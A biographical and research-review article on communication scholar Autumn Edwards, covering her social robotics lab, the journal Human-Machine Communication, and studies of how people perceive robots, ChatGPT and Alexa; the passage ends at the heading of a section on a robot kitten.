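# Autumn Edwards, scholar of human-machine communication

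## Education, career and the founding of a laboratory and a journal

Autumn P. Edwards is a professor of communication at Western Michigan University in Kalamazoo. She studies what people believe about the machines they talk to, and how those beliefs shape the conversation. As of 2026, she co-directs the Communication and Social Robotics Labs, is editor-in-chief of the journal *Human-Machine Communication*, and is a Theodore von Kármán Fellow at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. She has written more than 80 research articles and book chapters, according to her faculty profile. She has done much of her research on robots with the same few colleagues.

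Human-machine communication (HMC) is the creation of meaning between people and machines, and also the field that studies it. Research on communication technology had mostly treated the device as a channel between people, like a telephone, but HMC treats the machine as a partner in the exchange. In an interview for Western Michigan University's *Hey, Siri* (2019), Edwards said that with voice assistants and the first social robots, people had begun turning to technology as a source and a listener, "talking to it, not through it." The editors of the journal *Human-Machine Communication* define the field broadly to include chatbots and other AI software, robots, people with technological augmentations (cyborgs), and communication inside virtual and augmented reality.

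Social robots are built to interact with people through speech, gesture or other social signals. *Talking to Robots* (Ware, 2016), a magazine article about Edwards's lab, opens with the example of ASIMO, the humanoid that played soccer with Barack Obama in Japan in 2014. A telepresence robot, roughly a video screen on wheels, is a borderline case because a person steers it from elsewhere and does the talking. The lab has worked with both social and telepresence robots.

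Computers are Social Actors (CASA) is a research paradigm based on the idea that people often apply the same rules to machines with social cues as they do to other people. Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University developed it in the 1990s. In one of their best-known experiments, people who had just worked with a computer rated it more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as they might soften their judgment of someone when speaking to that person directly.

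### Education and early research

Edwards earned a bachelor's degree at Texas Tech University in 1999, a master's at the University of Kansas in 2001 and a doctorate in communication at Ohio University in 2006. She held graduate teaching and research positions at Kansas and Ohio and joined Western Michigan University in 2005, according to the university's *Two will be honored at convocation with Distinguished Teaching Awards* (2014). WMU News (2010) listed her among the new associate professors in May 2010. The trustees promoted her to full professor on June 29, 2017, effective from the 2017–18 academic year, according to the university's *WMU trustees approve faculty tenure and promotions* (2017).

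Her first research concerned personal theories of communication, the largely unspoken ideas that people hold about what communication is and what it can do. One person may think of talk mainly as a way to pass along information, and another as the way people build a life together. A researcher can then ask whether the two behave differently as neighbors or as partners. While still a doctoral student, Edwards looked for associations between people's views of communication and their views of human nature and the world (*Theories of communication, human nature, and the world*, 2004). Her next paper on the theme, *An Investigation of the Relationship between Implicit Personal Theories of Communication and Community Behavior* (2007), was about conduct in the community. An author biography from her years as an associate professor, which the bookseller TextbookRush reproduces, adds relational health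 and personal well-being to the things such theories might influence.

Official descriptions of Edwards's field were slow to reflect her work on robots. When she spoke at Missouri State University on February 21, 2017, the university's announcement, *Tuesday, Feb. 21*, described her as an associate professor whose interests were interpersonal communication and communication theory, face to face and through computers. It described her recent work on how people's online messages affect the impressions others form of them, but did not mention robots. By then she had co-directed a robotics lab for more than two years and had been publishing on robots since 2014.

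Edwards's reasons for turning to machines can only be inferred. In 2019 she explained where the idea for the journal had come from, but she was describing the field, not her own change of subject. Her interest in people's beliefs about communication may have led her there. Her early papers asked what follows from those beliefs. By the time of Robohub's *30 women in robotics you need to know about* (2020), her biography described a concern with people's beliefs about "the nature of communicators and of communication," and with how those beliefs shape, and are changed by, their dealings with social robots. Adding communicators to her earlier subject was natural once some of them were no longer human. The influence of her colleague Chad Edwards may explain the change equally well. TextbookRush prints his biography beside hers, and human-robot interaction appears among his interests but not among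 hers.

### The laboratory

Edwards set up the Communication and Social Robotics Lab in 2014 with Chad Edwards, also of Western Michigan's School of Communication, and Patric Spence, then at the University of Kentucky, where a corresponding lab opened. The three directors later recalled in *Life Is a Lab* (Edwards, Edwards and Spence, 2018) that they started with no budget and paid for the first two robots themselves. They also lacked a humanoid robot fit for research, so a student asked an online community of robot developers whether anyone would give one away. A lightly used one arrived four months later, free of charge.

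By May 2015 the lab had four robots, most of them telepresence machines. In *WMU Studies Our Relationship With Robots*, Chad Edwards told the public radio station WMUK about the exception, a humanoid called J.D. that was no more than a foot tall. The previous fall, one of J.D.'s arms broke and gave off smoke while the lab was programming it to perform the dance from Michael Jackson's "Thriller." The students felt sorry for it for a week and talked to it soothingly during the repair, which they called robot surgery. An anecdote about a few students proves nothing, but it illustrates anthropomorphism, or attributing human qualities to something that is not human, among people who knew exactly how the machine worked.

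Chad Edwards studied instructional communication, or how teachers and students communicate, before he turned to robots, and much of his later work puts a machine in the teacher's place. He describes more than a decade of such projects in the abstract for *Teaching Machines, Machines Teaching*, a 2026 lecture at ZeMKI, the University of Bremen's center for media research. They include a Twitter bot that answered health questions, a telepresence robot that lectured on business and a robotic pet for isolated students. Spence specialized in crisis communication, which is reflected in the lab's studies of how people process machine-generated warnings and risk messages.

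David Westerman of North Dakota State University (NDSU) was a co-author from the start. In 2014 the four wrote a first paper on people's expectations of talking with a robot. Together they introduced the "human-to-human interaction script," their name for people's initial expectation of, and preference for, communicating with another human. Westerman has studied how human chatbots seem to their users, and he wrote with the other three about social presence, the sense of being with another during an interaction. The directors listed him as a faculty affiliate of the lab in 2018, while Edwards's current university profile lists him as a co-director. He also directs NDSU's social robotics lab, which describes its work as the study of "how (and how not)" people create meaning with robots, following a definition of HMC by the communication scholar Andrea Guzman.

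Students did a large share of the lab's work. In 2016, up to nine undergraduates and two graduate students worked there on independent-study assignments, and Edwards told Ware that they were the "heartbeat of the lab." The directors based their approach on the philosopher John Dewey, who held that education reorganizes a person's experience so that it means more and guides later experience better. Newcomers spent several months observing and assisting on other people's studies. They then looked for a gap in the literature, wrote a case for their own question, and worked with the directors to fit suitable measures into a study already under way. According to Edwards and colleagues, students often then began to propose whole experiments. Others took on jobs that had little to do with research, such as web design, filming or looking after the machines. The lab also worked with the university's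 libraries to test a telepresence robot as a roving librarian, and with its nursing school to explore virtual reality for training.

Some early undergraduates stayed in the field. Matthew Craig met Edwards while majoring in organizational communication. He graduated in 2017 and remained for a master's degree, during which he studied how people judge robots that ask for rights. He has since written with several of the directors.

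Brianna Fitzpatrick, writing for Western Michigan's alumni in the lab's first year, called it one of few in the nation to study robots from a communication approach. Two years later Chad Edwards said it was the only lab in the discipline that he and his colleagues knew of with a focus on social robotics. By 2019 the university was claiming the country's first robotics lab housed in a communication department and its first undergraduate course in human-machine communication. Both claims are the university's own, and they are narrow, since engineers, computer scientists and psychologists had been running human-robot interaction labs for years. Autumn Edwards predicted that such a course would be standard in communication programs within five to ten years.

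The second lab moved from Kentucky to the University of Central Florida, where Spence had taken a post by 2018. The two labs are autonomous but work in similar ways and share projects, so a student at one can write with faculty at the other. Hope College, a small liberal arts college in Michigan, now has a lab with the same name. Austin Beattie, an assistant professor there, joined the Western Michigan lab as a master's student and now mentors its researchers, according to the college.

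### The journal and the field's association

The university announced *Human-Machine Communication* in December 2019, with Edwards as editor-in-chief and Chad Edwards and Spence as associate editors. She traced the idea for the journal to conversations at international conferences with scholars of communication, media, psychology and human-robot interaction, who had no single place to publish such work. She also argued for acting quickly, because if communication scholars were absent from the earliest conversations about these machines, they would have no say in the ethics or in which norms of behavior the machines reinforced. For example, she said Alexa and Siri then performed worse when users said "please" and "thank you," which rewarded people for being curt.

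The journal's first volume appeared in 2020. Leopoldina Fortunati, a sociologist at the University of Udine in Italy, curated it as the first feature editor. Edwards introduced her as a feminist and Marxist thinker who would ask what robots mean for labor and for privileged and underprivileged groups. These questions about whole societies widened a program that had grown out of conversations between one person and one machine. Fortunati and Edwards's partnership began before the journal and extended well beyond it. In a September post, Chad Edwards (2025) wrote that Fortunati had been Autumn Edwards's collaborator and writing partner nearly every week for 12 years.

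The University of Central Florida hosts the journal in its online repository. It is "diamond" open access, so neither readers nor authors pay. The journal had reached Volume 11 by October 2025, a pace of about two volumes a year. It now takes submissions each January and July and releases an issue six months after each deadline. Volume 13, the second of 2026, includes work on chance public encounters with the four-legged robot Spot and an experiment on whether people can grow close to a large language model.

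Citation figures suggest that researchers read the journal. Its CiteScore for 2023 was 10.0, in the 97th percentile in Scopus. CiteScore is the average number of citations per document over four years, a period that covered the journal's entire existence up to then. A small journal in a new field can score high if a few articles that orient readers to the field draw most of the citations, so the score is better evidence of the journal's standing within HMC than of the quality of its papers overall.

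Edwards, Chad Edwards and Spence still held their posts in 2026. Katrin Etzrodt was by then the feature editor, and she and Edwards wrote the editorial for Volume 12 (2026) of *Human-Machine Communication*. Etzrodt, whose contribution has been largely theoretical, had compared two of the field's main ideas in the journal with Margot van der Goot. These were the "media equation," the claim behind CASA that people respond to media much as they respond to people, and "media evocation," the idea that a machine prompts people to reconsider what counts as a thing or a someone. The second idea is close to Edwards's interest in how people decide what kind of being they are talking to.

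According to her profile, Edwards was "involved in the creation" of the HMC interest group at the International Communication Association (ICA). The lab co-sponsored events before and after ICA's annual meetings in 2016, 2017 and 2018. Chad Edwards has since chaired the group, according to Western Michigan University's *Chad Edwards*. The first separate conference devoted to HMC was held in September 2025.

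### Books and honors

Edwards's most widely used book is probably *The Communication Age: Connecting and Engaging*, a textbook she wrote with Chad Edwards, Shawn Wahl and Scott Myers. SAGE published four editions of it from 2013 to 2023. She and Adam Tyma edited *Communication Is...: Perspectives on Theory*, which is on the same subject as her earliest papers.

Her largest book on robots is *The De Gruyter Handbook of Robots in Society and Culture* (Fortunati and Edwards, 2024), a reference work of almost 500 pages. It covers machines from voice assistants to humanoids, and its contributors include linguists, lawyers, sociologists, psychologists and communication scholars. The two editors wrote the introduction and a later chapter together, and Spence, Chad Edwards and Craig contributed another chapter. Autumn Edwards's university profile still lists the handbook as forthcoming, but De Gruyter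 published it on September 23, 2024.

The lab became the subject of a book a year later. In *Creating Communication and Media Research Labs*, Edwards, Edwards and Spence (2025) expanded their 2018 advice into a short guide, with case studies by directors of other labs, including those at Bremen, Stanford and Hope College. In the essay *From concept to community*, America Edwards, Craig and colleagues (2025), including Autumn Edwards, discussed who leads a lab next, a problem that a lab can no longer ignore after ten years.

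Edwards's best-documented honor is Western Michigan's Distinguished Teaching Award, which she received in October 2014. It is the university's highest honor for work with students, and 19 people had received it before that year. A student who had taken two graduate courses with her praised her for making difficult theory and quantitative methods clear. Another, who first met her in a lecture class of more than 100, said she engaged the class and encouraged critical thinking and creativity. A colleague credited her with helping to create a course that the school requires of all its majors and minors, and with co-founding a research lab where undergraduates learned the basics of research. The university's account of the award does not mention robots, and this lab may have preceded the Communication and Social Robotics Lab. A student profile on the university's page *Communication and Social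 Robotics Lab* refers to work the previous spring in a lab called SERL.

Autumn Edwards received the Kim Giffin Research Award from Kansas and the Claude Kantner Research Fellowship at Ohio, the two universities where she trained. Her biographies list both without dates or citations. She and Chad Edwards both hold the von Kármán fellowship, part of an RWTH Aachen program that brings established researchers from abroad to work with the university's own.

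In October 2020 the organization Women in Robotics put Edwards on its annual list of 30 women in the field. The list is meant more to make women visible than to honor them. Its compilers wrote that people rarely see women in robotics and so assume that women contribute little, and they urged readers to use the names when looking for speakers and panelists. Most of the others that Women in Robotics (2020) chose were engineers, computer scientists or company executives, while Edwards was listed for her research on what people take a robot to be.

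## Experiments on how people judge robots and humans

In most of the experiments Edwards has run with her colleagues, some people rate a human and others rate a robot that does much the same thing. The earliest experiments measured what people expect when they learn that the partner they are about to meet is a machine.

### The human-to-human interaction script

In psychology, a script is a person's stored knowledge of how a familiar kind of event unfolds, such as ordering before eating at a restaurant. First conversations also have a script, with greetings, small talk and questions about work or home. People have learned it almost entirely from other people, so they start out expecting and preferring a human partner.

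Three predictions follow for people who hear that their partner will be a robot. They should feel more uncertain, because the script gives little idea of what a robot can understand or how it will answer. They should like the partner less, since small talk sometimes leads to friendship and a robot is a poor candidate for a friend. They should also feel less social presence.

*How to express social presence* recounts that John Short and colleagues originally defined social presence as "the degree of salience of the other person in the interaction." They were writing in the 1970s about telecommunications, and were concerned with how much of a person comes through the medium. When the concept is applied to robots, it concerns whether the machine seems like someone at all.

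In the first test, Spence, Westerman, Edwards and Autumn Edwards (2014) told some people that they would interact with a robot and others that they would interact with another person, then measured their expectations. The results supported all three predictions. Since nobody had seen or heard a partner, the difference between the groups can only have come from the word "robot" and what it called to mind. This isolated the effect of expectations, but each participant was judging an imagined robot, and one may have pictured a film android while another pictured a vacuum cleaner.

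Chad Edwards led *Initial Interaction Expectations with Robots* (2016), with the same three co-authors. The researchers told 145 students to expect either a human or a social robot as a partner, and measured their expectations before and after they viewed an image of the partner for about 30 seconds. The students did not talk with the partner. The three predictions held again. After the image, average liking was 3.55 for the human and 2.80 for the robot.

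The researchers reverse-scored some of the study's scales, so readers have to check what a high score means on each scale before comparing averages. On a reverse-scored 7-point scale, a 7 becomes a 1, a 6 becomes a 2, and so on. Researchers do this when a question is worded so that a higher answer means less of the quality they want to measure. For liking, a higher number means more liking.

One figure in the results also looks wrong. The paper's table gives an effect size of .40 for uncertainty, alongside a *t* value of 2.47 with 144 degrees of freedom. A common measure of effect size, eta squared, is the share of all the variation in people's answers that goes with the group they were in. It can be worked out from the two other numbers:

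eta squared = t² ÷ (t² + degrees of freedom) = 6.10 ÷ (6.10 + 144) ≈ .04

So whether the partner was a robot accounted for about 4% of the variation in students' uncertainty, not 40%. A true value of .40 would have required a *t* of nearly 10. (Two separate groups totaling 145 people should leave 143 degrees of freedom, but that does not change the answer.) The obvious explanation is a misplaced decimal point, but the table may instead report a different measure, Cohen's *d*, which comes to about .41 on the same figures. Either way, the difference in uncertainty is real but modest.

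The third test, *Initial Expectations, Interactions, and Beyond with Social Robots* (2019), was the first in which people interacted with a real robot. The same four researchers, now with Autumn Edwards as lead author, found that one brief interaction lowered uncertainty and raised social presence. If a short meeting can shift the ratings, the 2014 and 2016 studies measured initial impressions rather than settled judgments.

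The three studies provide stronger evidence for people's lower initial expectations of robots than for the reason behind them. People might expect less of a robot because their script for conversation calls for a human, because they have rarely met a robot, or because they dislike the idea of one. A quick fall in uncertainty fits unfamiliarity about as well as it fits a script. To separate these explanations, researchers would need people who know robots well and still prefer a human for a first conversation.

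### The correspondence bias

People form expectations before a conversation, and once their partner has spoken, they judge what the words reveal about the speaker. They tend to infer that what someone says reflects that person's own attitude, even when they know the speaker had no choice. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias. For example, an audience may believe that a student supports an unpopular policy even though her debate coach ordered her to defend it.

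In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (2022), Autumn and Chad Edwards tested whether people make the same inference about a machine. They adapted a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Joseph Forgas, whose participants read essays about French nuclear testing in the South Pacific. The Edwardses replaced the essays with one-minute video speeches on medical marijuana. In a 2019 survey they cite, 91% of Americans favored legalizing it, so a speech in favor counted as popular behavior and a speech against it as unpopular.

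They recruited 267 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each two dollars. They dropped anyone who failed the audio test, misreported the speaker's position or personally opposed legalization, which left 231. They varied three things independently (a 2 × 2 × 2 design), producing eight versions of the video task. The speaker was either a graduate assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank. The speech was for or against legalization, with only a few words changed between the two. The instructions described the position as either the speaker's choice or an assignment. Each participant saw one version, then rated what the speaker truly believed, how confident they were in that judgment, and how the speaker came across.

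| Speaker and position | Inferred support, speech for | Inferred support, speech against | Impression, speech for | Impression, speech against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, chosen | 5.72 | 3.81 | 6.10 | 4.93 |
| Human, assigned | 5.31 | 4.00 | 5.74 | 5.19 |
| Robot, chosen | 5.91 | 2.62 | 5.78 | 3.91 |
| Robot, assigned | 5.63 | 2.48 | 5.29 | 4.71 |

*Average ratings from Edwards and Edwards. Both scales run from 1 to 7. Higher numbers mean more inferred support for legalization, or a better impression.*

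Participants showed the bias when judging both speakers, but more strongly with the robot, Pepper. When the speaker had been assigned to argue against legalization, they rated the human's real view at 4.00, the midpoint of the scale, and the robot's at 2.48, well on the side of opposition. The speaker's expressed position explained 23% of the variation in the attitudes participants inferred for the human and 58% for the robot.

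The whole difference came from the unpopular speeches, those against medical marijuana. For speeches in favor, participants inferred about the same support from the human as from the robot. Edwards and Edwards describe this as greater "dispositional culpability" for robots, meaning that people more readily attributed the robot's unpopular speech to its own attitude. A simpler explanation may be that participants who knew that nearly all Americans support medical marijuana had reason to doubt that the human meant a speech against it. They had no such knowledge about robots' opinions, so they could judge the robot's attitude only by its speech.

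Whether the speaker had a choice made no reliable difference to the attitudes people inferred. This is the basis for calling the result a bias, but free choice should make a speech more revealing, and even a human who had freely chosen to argue against legalization got an average of 3.81, barely on the side of opposition. Some participants may not have noticed or believed what the instructions said about choice. The researchers checked that people remembered the speaker's position, but they report no check on whether people remembered if it was chosen or assigned. The researchers also say that people held the robot more responsible for its forced unpopular speech than for its chosen one, but the difference, 2.48 against 2.62, is too small to support that interpretation.

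The impression ratings suggest that at least some participants did notice. They rated the robot 3.91 when it had chosen the unpopular side and 4.71 when it had been made to take it. So people still attributed the unpopular opinion to the robot, but thought better of the robot if it had been given no choice. The corresponding change for the human was small and not statistically significant. Because that change was in the same direction and the paper tests the two speakers separately, the evidence that people excuse robots *more* than humans is weaker than the evidence that they excuse robots.

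Participants were also more confident in their judgments of the robot than of the human, with averages of 4.95 and 4.42 on a 7-point scale. Being told that a position was assigned did not make them less confident.

### What a robot's "true attitude" could be

It is odd that people were more certain about the beliefs of Pepper, a robot reciting a script, than about those of a person. Participants asked what the robot "truly believes" could have thought this meant an inner opinion like their own, the opinion of whoever programmed the robot, or just the position it was built to express. The task did not help them distinguish these meanings. It introduced the speech as "written by" the robot, and the answer scale ran from opposing legalization to supporting it, with no option for a speaker that believes nothing.

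Edwards and Edwards favor the last of these meanings. They first argue against calling the result an error. An observer never knows whether a person assigned to a position also holds it, so the inference may be correct even with humans. They see even less reason to call it an error with a robot, because a programmed machine does not seem able to hold an attitude at odds with its behavior.

Edwards and Edwards then turn to the psychologist Bertram Gawronski, who distinguished several routes to the correspondence bias. Some people do not accept that circumstances constrain behavior. Others accept it but are too distracted or unmotivated to apply it, and still others set circumstances aside because the act seems so revealing. But people can also arrive at the bias by taking circumstances *very* seriously. An observer who sees someone in a frightening situation may use the situation to interpret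 ambiguous behavior as anxious, and then conclude that this is an anxious person. Edwards and Edwards think something similar may happen with robots. People know that a robot does what its program makes it do. If the program determines everything the robot does, then it is also the robot's disposition, and the robot's behavior fully shows its attitude. Someone who reasons this way will give the same answers on a questionnaire as someone who has ignored the program.

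They say a human attitude is "held," since a person can have an attitude and conceal it, while a robot's may be "beheld," consisting of whatever observers see the robot do. They suggest that people may act as social psychologists toward other humans, looking for the motive behind an act, and as behaviorists toward robots, treating behavioral tendencies as all there is to the mind.

Edwards and Edwards acknowledge that this is a proposal, not a finding. Nobody asked the participants what they meant by a robot's belief, and the two write that settling the matter will require doing so. The proposal explains the higher confidence well, since there is less to be unsure of if nothing is hidden. It explains less well why people should think better of a robot that was forced to speak, because if the robot's program and character are the same thing, being forced should not excuse what it says.

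### Robot teachers and robot messages

In *Robots in the classroom* (2016), Edwards, Edwards and colleagues had students take the same lesson from either a human teacher, who appeared through a telepresence robot, or an autonomous social robot. Students rated both as credible, but the human more so. They also reported more affective learning from the human, meaning a more positive attitude toward the material. Behavioral learning, the willingness to act on what the lesson recommended, was higher with the robot. The researchers suggest this could be due to a "machine heuristic," a mental shortcut by which people give extra weight to advice because it comes from a machine.

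Five years later, in *Human-Robot Teaming Configurations*, Abendschein, Edwards and colleagues (2021) showed 215 undergraduates a lecture of about three minutes on the definition of communication. A human taught it with a robot assistant, a robot taught it with a human assistant, or the two shared the teaching equally. Students rated the human-led team higher than the robot-led team on every measure. On 7-point scales, the gap was about half a point for competence (5.95 against 5.47) and more than a point for goodwill, the sense that the instructors care about the student (5.08 against 3.86). Social presence was 4.08 for the human-led team and 3.29 for the robot-led one.

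The equal partnership mostly scored between the other two classes, and on most measures it did not differ significantly from the human-led class. Abendschein and colleagues conclude that students objected to the absence of a human in charge, not to the presence of a robot. The experiment only partly supports this, because no group saw a human teaching alone, so it is unknown whether adding a robot assistant lowered the scores. Because the pandemic ruled out live classes, students saw slides and photographs with voice-overs, and the lead instructor spoke for over 90% of the time in the two unequal versions. Students who seemed to be judging a robot's authority may therefore have been reacting partly to three minutes of its voice.

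Chad Edwards describes the whole series similarly in the abstract for his December 2026 lecture at ZeMKI. He writes that students find machine teachers credible and learn from them, though human teachers still do slightly better. He adds that a machine's voice, appearance and apparent age affect how much students trust it.

Another experiment concerns people's unspoken theories of what communication is, the subject of Autumn Edwards's earliest papers. A message design logic is a working model of communication that shapes how a person words a message to reach a goal. In the first of the three logics, the expressive, communication is a way to pass on what one thinks. In the conventional logic, it is a cooperative game with social rules. In the rhetorical logic, people use it to create and negotiate who they are to each other and what situation they are in. If a member of a team keeps missing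 deadlines, an expressive speaker might say how annoying that is, and a conventional one might point out that members are obliged to deliver on time. A rhetorical speaker might suggest that the colleague has taken on too much and propose a new division of the work, so that the colleague can improve without losing face.

Edwards, Edwards and Gambino (2020), in *The Social Pragmatics of Communication with Social Robots*, applied the theory to robots. They asked 511 American adults to judge a robot in a hypothetical situation where one party has to correct another's behavior. Participants judged the robot that used rhetorical messages most favorably, rating it more likely to succeed, better at motivating the other person and protecting their dignity, and more competent, credible and attractive. Studies of human speakers had found the same preference. In written comments, participants also described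 the robot's approach to communication differently depending on which logic it used, so they seem to have inferred how the robot understood communication.

### People, robots and the CASA paradigm

The interaction-script studies and the lower ratings of robot teachers count against a simple version of CASA, the idea that people apply social rules to machines. In that version, people respond to a robot just as they would to a person. The experiments give much more support to the claim that the same things make either kind of partner look better or worse. A considerate message improves people's opinion of a robot, as it does of a person, and people infer the attitudes of both from their speeches.

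Studies by other researchers show much the same division. Lew and Walther (2023) varied how quickly and how relevantly a partner replied in an online shopping chat. Fast, relevant replies made both humans and chatbots more credible, but people found the chatbots less socially attractive however they replied. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 146 studies in which people dealt with a human or with a machine that performed equally well. On average, people liked the machines less, by about a third of a standard deviation, felt less social presence with them, by a little over a quarter, and behaved less generously toward them. Yet they trusted the machines about as much in practice, disclosed as much about themselves and were about as satisfied with the exchange. Zhou and colleagues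 caution that the estimate for social presence, which comes from only nine studies, is not yet robust.

Similar results can also have different causes, and the correspondence-bias experiment contributes most on this point. The usual CASA procedure is to take a finding about people, replace one of them with a machine and test whether the finding still holds. If Edwards and Edwards had done only that, they would have reported only that the correspondence bias extends to robots. Because they also ran the experiment with a human speaker, they could see that the effect was larger for the robot and begin to ask whether it was the same effect. Their message-design study two years earlier had no human speaker, so its match with human communication depends on comparing its participants with those of older studies, a comparison they advise against relying on in the later paper.

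All of these studies randomly assigned people to conditions, so they are good evidence that the difference between conditions caused the difference in ratings. They provide much less evidence about how people relate to a machine over time. The participants were students or paid online volunteers, mostly American, and the correspondence bias appears to be stronger in Western cultures than elsewhere. Most participants read a description, looked at a picture or watched a short video instead of meeting a robot.

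Participants did not actually meet the robots, which may have led them to judge the robots less favorably than they would have in person. In the studies that Zhou and colleagues combined, people who only imagined an interaction rated the machine about seven-tenths of a standard deviation below the human on relational qualities such as rapport and empathy. Among people who actually interacted with a partner, the difference disappeared. The lab's work is therefore better evidence of lower expectations before meeting a robot than of lower opinions after getting to know one.

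The lab published these experiments between 2014 and 2022, before talking with large language models became common, and Pepper delivered a speech that people had written word for word. People who now talk to machines every day may bring a different script to a first meeting with a robot. The idea that a robot's attitude is simply what it does may also be harder to apply to a language model, which can produce arguments for legalizing marijuana in one conversation and against it in the next.

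## Surveys and interviews about machines in daily life

Besides running experiments, Edwards and her colleagues have questioned people about machines they already use, and about one that students took home for six weeks. Such studies rarely isolate causes, because the researchers don't randomly assign people to machines, but they include people who have had time to form habits and opinions.

### ChatGPT in five countries

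In 2023, students at five universities, one each in China, Italy, Kenya, Uruguay and the United States, answered the same online questionnaire about ChatGPT. In *Making Sense of the Role of ChatGPT in Education*, Fortunati, Edwards and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,800 responses. They asked whether students would use ChatGPT to write an assignment, use it in place of Google or Wikipedia, or pay for it. Students who had used it also reported how often they used it and how often they asked it for its sources. They then judged how it would affect people's ability to write, read, think and learn.

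The paper gives no month for the survey, but one question mentions a ChatGPT-4 subscription at $20 a month, so the survey must have taken place after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Students who did not pay had the free version, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5. Their answers are now about three years old and concern a much weaker program than students can use today.

Nearly all the students (96.6%) had heard of ChatGPT. Of those who said whether they had used it, about 78% had, ranging from 58.5% in the United States to 90.2% in Kenya. About 47% of users used it a few times a month or less, and 29% used it several times a week or more.

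| Country | Students in the sample | Users who said how often | Use it often or always | Never ask for its sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 508 | 325 | 39.1% | 16.0% |
| Italy | 573 | 272 | 20.6% | 46.3% |
| Kenya | 124 | 38 | 26.3% | 31.6% |
| Uruguay | 308 | 192 | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| United States | 287 | 150 | 10.7% | 35.3% |

*Figures from Fortunati and colleagues. Percentages are of users who answered each question. "Often" means several times a week, and "always" means daily or almost daily.*

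The researchers tested whether groups differed by more than chance would explain, using chi-squared tests for percentages and t-tests and analyses of variance for averages. American students were the most reluctant to use ChatGPT. Of those who answered, 79% would not use it to write an assignment, while more than half of the Chinese, Kenyan and Uruguayan students probably or definitely would. Among the Chinese students, 51% were willing to pay for it, while 86.4% of the Americans were not. Chinese students also expected more benefit from it, averaging 3.42 on a 5-point scale of how far it could help develop problem-solving, compared with 2.46 for the Americans.

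Men had used ChatGPT more than women (85.0% against 71.8%) and were more willing to pay (30.3% against 18.2%). They also expected slightly better effects on all seven skills in the questionnaire, including learning (an average of 3.65 against 3.40 out of 5). Students of science and technology had used it more than students of the humanities and social sciences (84.4% against 72.8%), but the two groups differed in their views of its effects on only three skills: understanding, learning and teaching. Humanities and social science students asked for sources more often. Both they and women thought it more important to know whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text.

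The researchers compared countries, genders and fields of study separately, but these groups overlap. Women made up 63.4% of the American sample, and 86.1% of the Americans were in the humanities or social sciences, so some of the apparent American reluctance may reflect gender or field of study. Field of study cannot explain the Italian reluctance, because about 70% of the Italians studied science or technology, which was associated with more use in the whole sample.

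Fortunati and colleagues suggest that people in China see technical progress as essential to the nation, that Americans and Italians dwell more on its drawbacks, and that in countries with fewer resources, a new tool is a bigger improvement on what students already have. These conjectures are reasonable, but the researchers did not ask students about any of them.

The paper's main conclusion is that students were cautious about ChatGPT or resisted the hype around it. Their infrequent use supports this, but nearly four in five had tried it within about a year of its release, which is fast for any technology. According to the discussion, students also thought it unimportant to know whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text, but their average answer was 3.59 out of 5, between "quite a bit" and "much."

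Fortunati and colleagues set the survey within a larger argument that technology companies have taken over education from families and schools, and that automation is capitalism's response to resistance from women at home and from young people who reject an outdated school system. Students' habits and opinions cannot settle these claims, because students could have given the same answers whether or not the claims are true.

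The survey shows how these groups of students differed when they answered the same questions in the same year. The results can't be extended to Kenyans or Americans in general, or even to students in each country, because the researchers used a convenience sample, meaning people they could easily reach. They warn against generalizing from it. The Kenyan figure for frequent use comes from ten people. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, which the paper cites, use was 87.5%, compared with 58.5% at the American university in this study. The later date and the choice of university may each explain some of that gap.

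### Alexa's gender and status

Two years before the ChatGPT survey, much of the same team had questioned 655 students in the United States and Italy about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Fortunati, Edwards and colleagues (2022) found in *Is Alexa female, male, or neutral?* that 80% chose "female" when asked for its gender, but only a minority called Alexa "she" or "her" when they wrote about it in their own words.

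The gap is even wider in a companion paper from the same survey, *Do People Perceive Alexa as Gendered?* (Fortunati, Edwards and colleagues, 2022). The students gave the first three words that came to mind when they thought of Alexa, and four coders, two from each country, sorted 1,786 words. Only 11 (0.6%) were "woman," "female" or "girl." Many more students wrote "virtual assistant" or "digital helper," or named something Alexa does, most often playing music.

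How far people see Alexa as female depends heavily on how researchers ask. Most students apparently judged Alexa's gender only when given a list of genders. But their free associations may have referred to gender indirectly. Fortunati and colleagues point out that "assistant" and "helper" can imply a woman, because people have long treated such jobs as women's work.

The students also rated Alexa's status as a communicator. More than half considered it inferior to humans, which fits the preference for human partners that the lab had found in first encounters. More than a third considered it equal or superior, a surprisingly high share given that many of the same students said it failed to understand simple requests. The researchers take this as evidence that people's ideas about what kinds of beings there are, and how they rank, are changing fast, but a single survey cannot show change without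 an earlier figure for comparison.

The students did not mainly think of Alexa as someone to talk to, either. Only 7% of their free associations concerned communication. When asked whether the topics they discussed with Alexa differed from those they wanted to discuss, 83% of those who answered saw no large difference. Some of the rest wanted a real conversation. "People aren't always around to talk to, Alexa is," wrote one American man.

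Fortunati and colleagues argue that assistants with feminine names and voices may reinforce an old view of women as subordinate, a concern Fortunati and Edwards also discussed in an essay on gender and machines. Their best evidence is that Italians who saw Alexa as female were more likely to consider it inferior. This association between two opinions does not establish that the voice lowered Alexa's status, and it is even weaker evidence that using Alexa changes how anyone treats women. Researchers could test the first claim by randomly assigning people assistants with male or female voices, but testing the second would require following users over time.

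Comparing the two countries is also difficult. The American students came from communication courses and the Italians from courses in multimedia science and technology. Nearly half of the Americans (47.7%) owned an Alexa device, against a quarter of the Italians, though many non-owners had used one belonging to family or friends. The Italians were more demanding. Some 57% expected better or even excellent performance, compared with 26% of the Americans, most of whom wanted Alexa to do what it was supposed to do. The researchers treat this as a cultural difference, but technology students might be more demanding in any country. (The abstract of the paper on Alexa's gender gives 322 Americans and 333 Italians. The companion paper reverses the two numbers, and its breakdown by gender supports the reversal.)

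A third paper from the survey, *Mass robotics* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), concluded that people used Alexa much as they had used earlier digital media, and that the CASA paradigm needed updating. The paper placed Alexa in an early phase of "domestication," the process by which people give a new technology a place in the home and in their routines. The survey covered a single moment in this process, while the lab's study of a robot pet covered several weeks.

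### Six weeks with a robot kitten

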